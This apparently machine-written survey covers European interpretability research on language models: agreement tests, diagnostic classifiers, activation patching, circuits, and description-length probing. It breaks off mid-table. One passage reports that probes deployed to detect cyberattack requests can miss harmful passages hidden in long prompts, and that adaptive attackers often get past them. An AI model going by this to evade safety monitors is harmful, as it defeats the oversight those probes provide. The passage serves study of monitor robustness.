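# European university research on the inner workings of language models

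## The groups, the models and the idea of a circuit

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. It stores what it has learned about language in millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. A person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights directly. Interpretability research tries to find out what they do by studying what information about a sentence the network holds at a given point in its computation, and whether that information affects the output.

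In Europe, much of this research developed within computational linguistics. From about 2016, university groups in Amsterdam, Tilburg, Edinburgh and elsewhere began to study neural networks using questions linguists had long asked about speakers, such as how they keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural. A second line of work started a few years later in American company laboratories and independent groups. Its researchers saw themselves more as reverse engineers than as grammarians, and they looked for "circuits", the parts of a network that together carry out a task.

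### Predicting the next token

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. So a model only needs to produce a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, without giving the network a definition of a subject or a plural.

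The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector for a token at a given layer or time step is called a hidden state. Nearly every method in this field either reads hidden states or changes them.

The early European work studied the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries two vectors forward, the hidden state h and a cell state c that serves as longer-term storage. At each step it computes three "gates" from the new token and the previous hidden state. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of each number in the old cell state survives, the input gate i sets how much of a freshly computed candidate vector g to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass on as the new hidden state:

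cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ means multiplying element by element, and tanh maps values to between −1 and 1. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 for one position in the cell state, the number there stays nearly unchanged across many words. An LSTM could in principle use such a position to store the fact that the subject was plural until the verb arrives.

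The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which today's large models use, has no such step-by-step memory. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a stack of layers that each add to a running sum, called the residual stream. For each token, the sum starts as a vector called the embedding. In every layer, an attention block and then a feed-forward block each compute an update, which the model adds to the sum.

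An attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side. For the token at position i, a head computes a score for every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and adds up transformed vectors from those positions in proportion:

head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

One matrix, W_QK, determines the attention weights and therefore which tokens the head draws on. The other, W_OV, determines what the head carries over from them. Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to get a set of neuron activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to return to the original size.

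After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because every block adds to the stream, the logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. This leaves aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic. An analyst can use the sum to measure how much a single head raised the logit for "are" relative to that for "is". An LSTM has no equally simple sum because its gates multiply one another.

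### The number-agreement test

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. Anything that matches the verb to the last noun before it will get this sentence wrong.

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned this into a test for neural networks, in which the network receives a sentence up to the verb and predicts the verb's form. Agreement interested linguists because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so the verb's form depends on the structure of the sentence rather than on distance. They had long used it to argue that people represent sentences hierarchically. People also make attraction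 errors, so the networks' performance can be compared with theirs. Test items are easy to collect, because every present-tense verb in a corpus provides one along with its correct answer.

Linzen and his co-authors collected about 1.35 million such items from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units directly on the choice between singular and plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases. Most sentences were easy, though, because the verb came soon after its subject, and even a version of the network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in just 4.2%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the common-noun version erred in more than 46%. With four attractors, the full network's error rate reached 17.6%.

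An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, falling below chance on the hardest sentences. Even a Google language model with about a billion parameters chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn this part of grammar from next-word prediction alone.

Less than two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), a collaboration between the University of Geneva, Facebook and Linzen himself, overturned that conclusion. The team trained larger and more carefully tuned LSTMs on next-word prediction in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could get the verb right just because dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. To rule this out, the team replaced each content word with a random one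 of the same grammatical form, which turned "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" into "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find".

The network's accuracy on the nonsense sentences was 85.5% in Italian, 74.1% in English, 80.8% in Hebrew and 88.8% in Russian, between 7 and 14 points below its accuracy on the original sentences. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 88.4% on the nonsense sentences and 94.5% on the originals, about three and two points above the network. The English figures are based on only 41 original sentences of two types, so English's last place means little. On Linzen's own test sentences, the new language model came close to his directly trained network. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the reversal to careful tuning, though they did not establish which change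 made the difference.

A high score on this test shows that a network has the relevant information somewhere. Linzen and his co-authors had already looked for its location by plotting the activation of individual units word by word. One unit tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural through a phrase like "of the boys" and reset at the word "that", which opens a new clause. They described this analysis as preliminary, and several of the European groups continued it.

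### Who does the work, and where

In Amsterdam, Willem Zuidema and his students trained small models to predict a property, such as number, from a network's hidden states. They named the method the diagnostic classifier and described it in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017). Others were using similar methods under other names, such as probing, and in 2018 the field got its own meeting.

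The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018, alongside EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology. Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, organised it with Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg. *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018) reports 76 submissions, more than the organisers had expected. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that over 600 people at the main conference signed up for the workshop. Zuidema's group won the best-paper award for a study of number agreement. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez of Edinburgh compared a language model's activations throughout training with those of networks trained to label words, and found that information about parts of speech appears before information about meaning or topic.

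Dutch public money then funded InDeep, a consortium led by Zuidema that brings together the University of Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen, the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and Radboud University in Nijmegen. Its partners include the telecoms company KPN, Deloitte and the music service Chordify. InDeep covers speech and music as well as text. The project page, InterpretingDL's *InDeep*, lists a grant of 2 million euros from the Dutch research council NWO and a planned run from mid-2021 to mid-2026. The University of Groningen's announcement, *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020), gives the slightly lower sum in its title. Gabriele Sarti earned the project's first doctorate, defending his thesis on machine translation at Groningen on 11 December 2025, according to InDeep's *Events* page.

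The rows for Dutch groups in the table below draw mainly on InDeep's *Members* page. Most of the groups have used several methods, so the last column gives only what each is best known for in this field.

| Place | People | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam | Willem Zuidema, Dieuwke Hupkes, Jaap Jumelet, Ivan Titov | Diagnostic classifiers; contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into parts due to different words |
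| Tilburg | Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała | Comparing which inputs a network treats as similar with which ones a linguistic analysis does, often in speech models |
| Groningen | Arianna Bisazza, Gabriele Sarti | Attribution: scoring how much each input token contributed to an output |
| VU Amsterdam | Antske Fokkens | Testing which properties of things word vectors encode |
| Radboud, Nijmegen | Louis ten Bosch, Iris Hendrickx | Analysing speech-recognition networks; annotated text data |
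| Edinburgh | Ivan Titov, Adam Lopez | Probes scored by description length; tracking what a model learns during training |
| Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, Barcelona | Javier Ferrando | Measuring how tokens draw on one another inside a transformer |

Copenhagen, Zurich, Lausanne and Oslo have groups of their own outside the Dutch consortium.

Titov appears twice because he works at both universities. *Bio* dates his Amsterdam post to 2013 and his Edinburgh post to 2017, and he is now a full professor at each. His work with doctoral students such as Elena Voita belongs to both universities, which is one reason they share a history.

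### The search for circuits

The other tradition began with vision networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying single neurons in one such network, InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (2020) presents three claims that they drew from this work and called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations that stand for something a person can understand. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can read algorithms off those weights. The third is that similar features and circuits recur in different networks.

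Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves. The weights connecting earlier curve detectors to such a neuron are arranged in the shape of the curve it detects. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their understanding, the result behaved much like the original. They acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that many neurons respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

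Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the company Anthropic extended the programme to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and began with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Much of the view of the transformer given above comes from them, including the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate (an idea they traced back to LSTMs) and attention heads as independent parts that each add a contribution. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They had made much less headway with feed-forward blocks, and called this a major weakness.

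The agenda is to decompose the model into parts, find the parts that do a given task, and confirm the finding by interfering with them. The standard method for this last step is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. It is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis.

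*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. The model continues the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome".

1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden states.
2. Run the target prompt and note the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token position replace the hidden state with the one saved from the source run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

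If the output moves towards "Paris", the transplanted hidden state carried enough information to change the answer. Replacing the last token's hidden state after the final layer trivially produces "Paris", because the unembedding predicts the next token from that state alone. To find where else a patch works, researchers repeat the third step across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the information may lie elsewhere or, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, later components may have compensated for the disturbance.

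Instead of taking the replacement from a single other sentence, some researchers use an average over many sentences, a vector of zeros, or the result of adding noise to the input. Zeros and noise can put the network into states that never arise on real text, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the whole procedure to a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an independent group in California. The model had to predict the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". It gave the correct name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name, "John", in 99.3% of cases.

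To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a refinement they called path patching. It replaces only the signal that passes from one head to a chosen later component. Here the replacement signal came from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If replacing a head's signal lowered the score of "Mary" relative to "John", the researchers added that head to the circuit and then looked for the heads that fed it. The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer a last group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

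To check the circuit, Wang and his co-authors replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average on sentences with unrelated names, and measured how well the model still did the task. They also tested whether the circuit left out anything the model uses and whether it contained anything unnecessary. The circuit did well on ordinary versions of these tests but failed the most demanding ones. The model also has "backup" name movers, heads that take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled, so intervening on the model can change the mechanism being studied. The study did not examine the feed-forward blocks, although the model could not do the task when all of those after the first layer were switched off.

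The meaning of "circuit" has changed. Olah's group used features as the nodes of a circuit. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, which are coarser but don't require a prior search for meaningful directions. Ferrando and colleagues, writing from Barcelona and Groningen, also use the coarser definition, treating circuits as subsets of a model's components. They note that the method requires someone to design sentence templates and matching counterparts for each new task, then inspect the results by hand. Automated searches later replaced part of this work, and shared benchmarks made their results comparable.

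## Diagnostic classifiers: testing what a hidden state encodes

Plotting the activation of single units, as Linzen and his co-authors did, works when a network has 50 units and one of them happens to track number, but works badly when a network spreads a property over many units or uses one unit for several purposes. It is also impractical for thousands of sentences, because nobody can inspect that many plots. The diagnostic classifier, which the Amsterdam group first presented at a workshop in 2016, replaces visual inspection with a prediction task. A researcher hypothesizes what the network is tracking, calculates the value it should have after every token, and trains a small model to predict those values from the hidden states. If the small model succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information.

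### Two ways to do a sum

Dieuwke Hupkes, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema developed the method on arithmetic. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* uses fully bracketed arithmetic expressions, such as (ten minus (five plus three)), as sentences and treats the answer to each as its meaning. These expressions are nested like phrases in natural language but lack its ambiguity and idiom. They also let the researchers specify exactly how a network might process a sentence from left to right.

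They described two procedures. A recursive strategy solves each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it stores the result so far along with the pending operator and starts again from zero, and when the bracket closes, it combines the two results. A cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so it always holds a running total for the whole expression. It only has to remember which signs apply, since a minus inside a bracket that follows another minus turns into a plus. For the expression (five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)), the two strategies hold these values:

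| After the token | Recursive | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| three | −1 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both arrive at the right answer, so the network's output cannot distinguish them. The values along the way can.

The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with only 15 hidden units. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, with gates but no separate cell state. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 copies to output the answers to expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most copies also handled lengths missing from the training data, with errors that grew slowly as the expressions got longer. The group took the best copy and trained one probe on the recursive values and another on the cumulative ones. Each probe was linear, meaning that it multiplies every number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results.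 The group used linear probes because a more powerful probe might do some of the arithmetic itself instead of reading out a value that was already there. Researchers later debated this problem more widely.

The cumulative probe's readings correlated with the true running totals at 0.95 on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, compared with 0.52 for the recursive strategy. Another probe, trained to detect whether the cumulative strategy would add or subtract the next number, was right at least 98% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% of the time on those with nine.

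The cumulative probes did very well on left-branching sums, such as (((two minus three) plus seven) minus five), and badly on right-branching ones, such as (five minus (seven plus (three minus two))), the reverse of what one would expect from the written procedure. That procedure uses its memory for signs in left-branching sums, where it has to return to an earlier sign each time a bracket closes, but not in right-branching ones, where all the brackets close at the end. The probes' readings also drifted with every token, while a true running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. That seems right, but the experiment compared only two candidates, and an untested third might fit better.

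### The same idea elsewhere

Several other groups published versions of this method in 2016. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tried to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a single vector representing the whole sentence. Their classifier could tell which of two words came first in 91% of cases from an LSTM's 1,000-number vectors, against 50% by chance.

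The word "probe" comes from research on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to every layer of an image network. They compared these classifiers to thermometers because they take readings throughout the network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

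In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), working in Tilburg, trained a three-layer GRU to read an image caption as an unbroken string of speech sounds and predict features of the image. They then used a probe to find the ends of words from the GRU's hidden states. The probe was right 88% of the time at the bottom layer, 86% at the middle one and 82% at the top, compared with 71% for always answering "no boundary". The upper layers, closer to the image, held less information about the form of the words. All these probes looked for properties of the input, but the Amsterdam group's probes also looked for the intermediate results of a procedure.

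### Where an LSTM keeps the subject's number

In *Under the Hood*, which won the best-paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) took the method from arithmetic to a real language model. They used the English LSTM that Gulordava's team had released, which has two layers of 650 units. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, saved its internal vectors at every token, and labelled each vector as singular or plural according to the main verb. For each layer, they trained separate probes on the hidden state, the cell state and each of the three gates, making ten in all.

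They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb form and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. Probes on the second layer's cell state were the most accurate, averaging 91% on the first kind and 65% on the second. The hidden state reached 90% and 62%. In the first layer, the cell state reached only 76% and 58%. Some test sets had little more than 50 sentences, so small differences between components mean little, but the gap between the layers is large.

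Accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and dropped between them. This was odd because the LSTM usually gets the verb right, so it must retain the subject's number until then. The team suspected that the number was still encoded between them, but in a different form. To test this, they used the temporal generalisation matrix, a technique from cognitive neuroscience that they credit to Jean-Rémi King and Stanislas Dehaene. It involves training a separate probe for each time step and testing each one on every time step, which gives a square table of accuracies. If the network stored number in the same way throughout, a probe trained at the subject would still work four words later.

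The team used sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. In sentences where the LSTM got the verb right, probes trained on any of steps 1 to 5 worked about as well on the others as on their own, with a slight dip at the attractor. Probes trained on the subject or the verb did poorly at other steps. The LSTM therefore seems to have at least two representations of number, a "surface" one at the subject and a more stable "deep" one that lasts through the words between subject and verb.

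In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the diagnostic classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the information about the subject's number had been lost. But a binary classifier that scores below chance may well be detecting the attractor's number instead. On either interpretation, the attractor mainly caused errors where the LSTM had already encoded the subject's number poorly.

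### Correcting the state at the subject

If the trouble starts at the subject, a correction there should help at the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Run the LSTM up to and including the subject, then pause it.
2. Apply the trained probes to the hidden state and cell state of each layer, and compare their predictions with the true number.
3. Shift each state slightly in the direction that most reduces the probe's error.
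4. Let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual.

The third step uses the gradient of the probe's error L with respect to the state h:

h ← h − η ∇ₕL

The team set the step size η to 0.5. For a linear probe that outputs a probability p of "plural" and is trained with the usual cross-entropy error, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is (p − y)w, where w is the probe's weight vector and y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The correction therefore moves the state along w, and moves it further the more p differs from y.

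The LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava's original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The correction lowered the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44, while that of "suggests" barely changed, from −5.75 to −5.69. The scores of the words in between also hardly changed.

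These percentages are less solid than they look because they come from only 41 English originals and nine nonsense variants of each. The gains amount to three more correct originals and 18 more correct variants out of 369. The procedure also can't be used to repair a language model, despite the reference to improving one in the paper's title, because the second step requires the right answer in advance. The experiment is useful mainly as evidence about probes.

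### Information that the network may not use

The probe is a separate model that plays no part in training the network. A successful probe therefore shows that the hidden states correlate with a property. Belinkov points out that it does not show whether the network's own predictions depend on that property, although early researchers had largely assumed that they do.

Three experiments give reason to take this objection seriously. Besides LSTMs, Adi and colleagues tested sentence vectors made by averaging the word vectors, which discards word order. Their classifier still recovered the order of two words 70% of the time, probably because some words tend to come before others. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, although an untrained network has not learned to use anything. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*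 (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could recover a property even from networks trained on data where it had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task.

The correction experiment does much to answer the objection, at least for number in this LSTM. If the probes had found a pattern that the rest of the network does not use, shifting the state along their weights would not have changed the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features that are "actually used by the LSTM".

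The 2018 experiment did not show that the shift changed only grammatical number. Jacqueline Harding, a member of the team, later took up this problem in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which sets three conditions for saying that a network represents a property: its states carry information about the property, the network uses this information, and the states can misrepresent the property. Testing the last condition means correcting a state and checking whether the output improves, as the 2018 experiment did. For a clean test, the correction has to work for every plausible way of reading the property from the state and leave other properties roughly unchanged. The 2018 method only approximates this test because it uses a single probe for each state.

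A correction also shows only that the network responds when someone improves the information, not how much it relies on that information in normal operation. Removing the information can test this. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did so in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a transformer from Google that learns by filling in masked words using the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed the hidden-state directions it relied on, and repeated this with new linear probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

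Elazar and colleagues' probes identified a word's part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing this information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, they found no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the property's importance to BERT's predictions, though six cases are too few to be conclusive. They had also removed the information only just before the output, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they masked the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

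The Amsterdam and BERT studies are compatible, although Belinkov presents them as reaching contrary conclusions. The Amsterdam study showed that a probe can find information the network uses, and the BERT study showed that high accuracy alone is not enough to establish that a probe has done so.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, a group from Paris, Pisa, Cambridge and Zurich, then applied the removal method to number agreement in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). They found that BERT's accuracy on Linzen's sentences fell roughly in step with the amount of number information they removed. However, removing directions found by a probe trained on nouns had little effect at the verb's position, and the same was true of verb directions at the subject, so BERT evidently encodes the number of nouns and verbs separately. Removing number at the subject reduced accuracy only up to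 layer 8, and removing it at the verb did so only after layer 9, so the information had passed from the subject to the verb by then.

Number agreement is a favourable case for probing because a network that passes the agreement test must be using grammatical number somehow. There is no similar guarantee that a network needs phrase boundaries, so a probe's success in detecting them is little evidence that the network uses them until someone intervenes on the hidden states.

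### Linear probes in 2025 and 2026

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of this kind of research to 2016–2019. Researchers have since used linear probes for many purposes besides studying grammar. *LPASS* (2025) uses them to find security holes in software, and lists earlier work on document ranking, false statements by models, and reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

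Companies also use probes to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest method is a linear probe that scores the hidden state of every token and averages the scores. Probes add little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model checking the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini.

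When a probe is used to detect harmful intent, it matters less whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A correlate of harmful intent is enough as long as the correlation holds, but it may not hold on new kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging across tokens can hide a harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average helped, but attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence still often got through.

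*Detection Without Correction* (2026) also reports a gap between reading information from hidden states and using it to control behaviour. Probes could detect signs that a language model was about to give a false answer, but pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. In models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output predicted false answers at least as well as the probes did. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could detect the signs before the model produced any tokens.

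## How much a probe's success shows: mutual information and description length

A probe can also mislead regardless of whether the network uses the information. Probes learn from labelled examples, often hundreds of thousands. With that many, a probe may learn the task itself, using the hidden states only to recognise the words in the sentence. Its accuracy would then show little about what the network learned in training. The Amsterdam group had kept its diagnostic classifiers linear partly for this reason. Experiments with random networks and random labels showed how serious the problem was. In 2020, researchers in Edinburgh and Amsterdam and a group in Cambridge and Zurich drew nearly opposite lessons from it.

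### Random networks and random labels

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs trained on tasks such as language modelling and translation, along with an untrained LSTM with random weights. The probes assigned each word either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 "supertags", finer categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. On the untrained LSTM, the probes reached 94% accuracy for parts of speech and 85% for supertags, only 3 and 8 percentage points below the best trained model. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag would have given 90% and 72%, so even the untrained hidden states supplied useful information besides the word itself.

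An LSTM with random weights still blends neighbouring words into each hidden state. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recognising combinations of words and memorising their tags. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, accuracy on parts of speech fell to about 75% for the untrained LSTM but only to 95% for the best trained one. Probes also identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained hidden states than from any of the trained ones. The trained networks had evidently learned some grammar, but most of the difference didn't show up in the probes' accuracy when they had plenty of labelled data.

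In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the labels. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

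Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models that read the text in opposite directions, with two hidden layers above an embedding layer. On the first hidden layer, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned labels with 71.2%. The difference, 26.0, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing that layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and raised selectivity to 16.6. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a 1,000-unit probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

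Layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

The control task isolates the probe's contribution only imperfectly. If the probe alone were responsible for learning the random labels, it should learn them equally well from any layer, but the linear probe's control accuracy was about 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a sharper anomaly with a method that queries a language model through prompts instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective method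 in the comparison by this measure, though another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Barez and colleagues still treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, which seems too strong.

Control tasks are still useful when researchers suspect a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well only by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, is 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

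### The cost of sending the labels

To separate real structure from memorisation, Zhang and Bowman had to restrict the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang had to restrict the probe's size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for both the amount of data and the size of the probe, so researchers don't have to set these limits by hand.

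Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states x₁, …, xₙ for n words, but only Alice has the words' part-of-speech labels y₁, …, yₙ. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states are clearly organised by part of speech, she can use this to shorten the message. The minimum length of the message, called the description length, measures how strong that organisation is.

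Without using the hidden states at all, she can send each label with a uniform code. With K possible labels, the total is

L_uniform = n log₂ K

If she and Bob already shared a trained probe p, she could do better:

L_p = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Sending a correct label takes one bit if the probe assigns it probability 1/2, and three bits if the probe assigns it 1/8. The total over all the labels is the cross-entropy loss that researchers minimise when they train a probe. But Bob, who receives the labels, doesn't have the probe, so the full message length has to account for it too. Otherwise, a large probe that had memorised every label would make the message look misleadingly short. Voita and Titov calculated the full length in two ways.

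The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message. Alice and Bob first agree on a probability distribution α over possible weights. Alice then learns a distribution β over the weights θ, instead of one exact value for each:

L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which grows as β moves away from α. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights come from β. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions needs little precision, so describing it takes few bits. Voita and Titov chose a form of α that favours switching off whole neurons during training, so the method also determines how large a probe the task needs.

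The online code avoids sending the weights:

1. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. She and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They use the same procedure and the same random starting point, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the second step with the enlarged set of labels.

If tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, θᵢ the probe trained on them, and S the number of blocks, the total is

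L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^{S−1} log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

An invented example shows what this measures beyond accuracy. Alice has 1,000 labels in four classes and sends them in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Two networks, A and B, supply different hidden states for the same words.

| Block | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 2 bits each: 200 | 2 bits each: 200 |
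| 300 labels | 1 bit each: 300 | 1.6 bits each: 480 |
| 600 labels | 0.5 bits each: 300 | 0.5 bits each: 300 |
| Total | 800 bits | 980 bits |

The uniform code would take 2,000 bits. By the last block the two probes perform equally well, so comparing only their final performance would show no difference. The online code is shorter for network A because its probe learns much of the pattern in the hidden states from 100 examples, while B's probe needs more.

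Voita and Titov also estimate how much of the online code's length is due to the probe. They subtract the number of bits it would take to encode the labels with a probe trained on all of them. If that is 0.5 bits per label here, the labels account for 500 bits, and the probe accounts for the remaining 300 with network A and 480 with B.

### Code lengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov first repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the approximately 950,000 labels with the uniform code would take roughly five million bits. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

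| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
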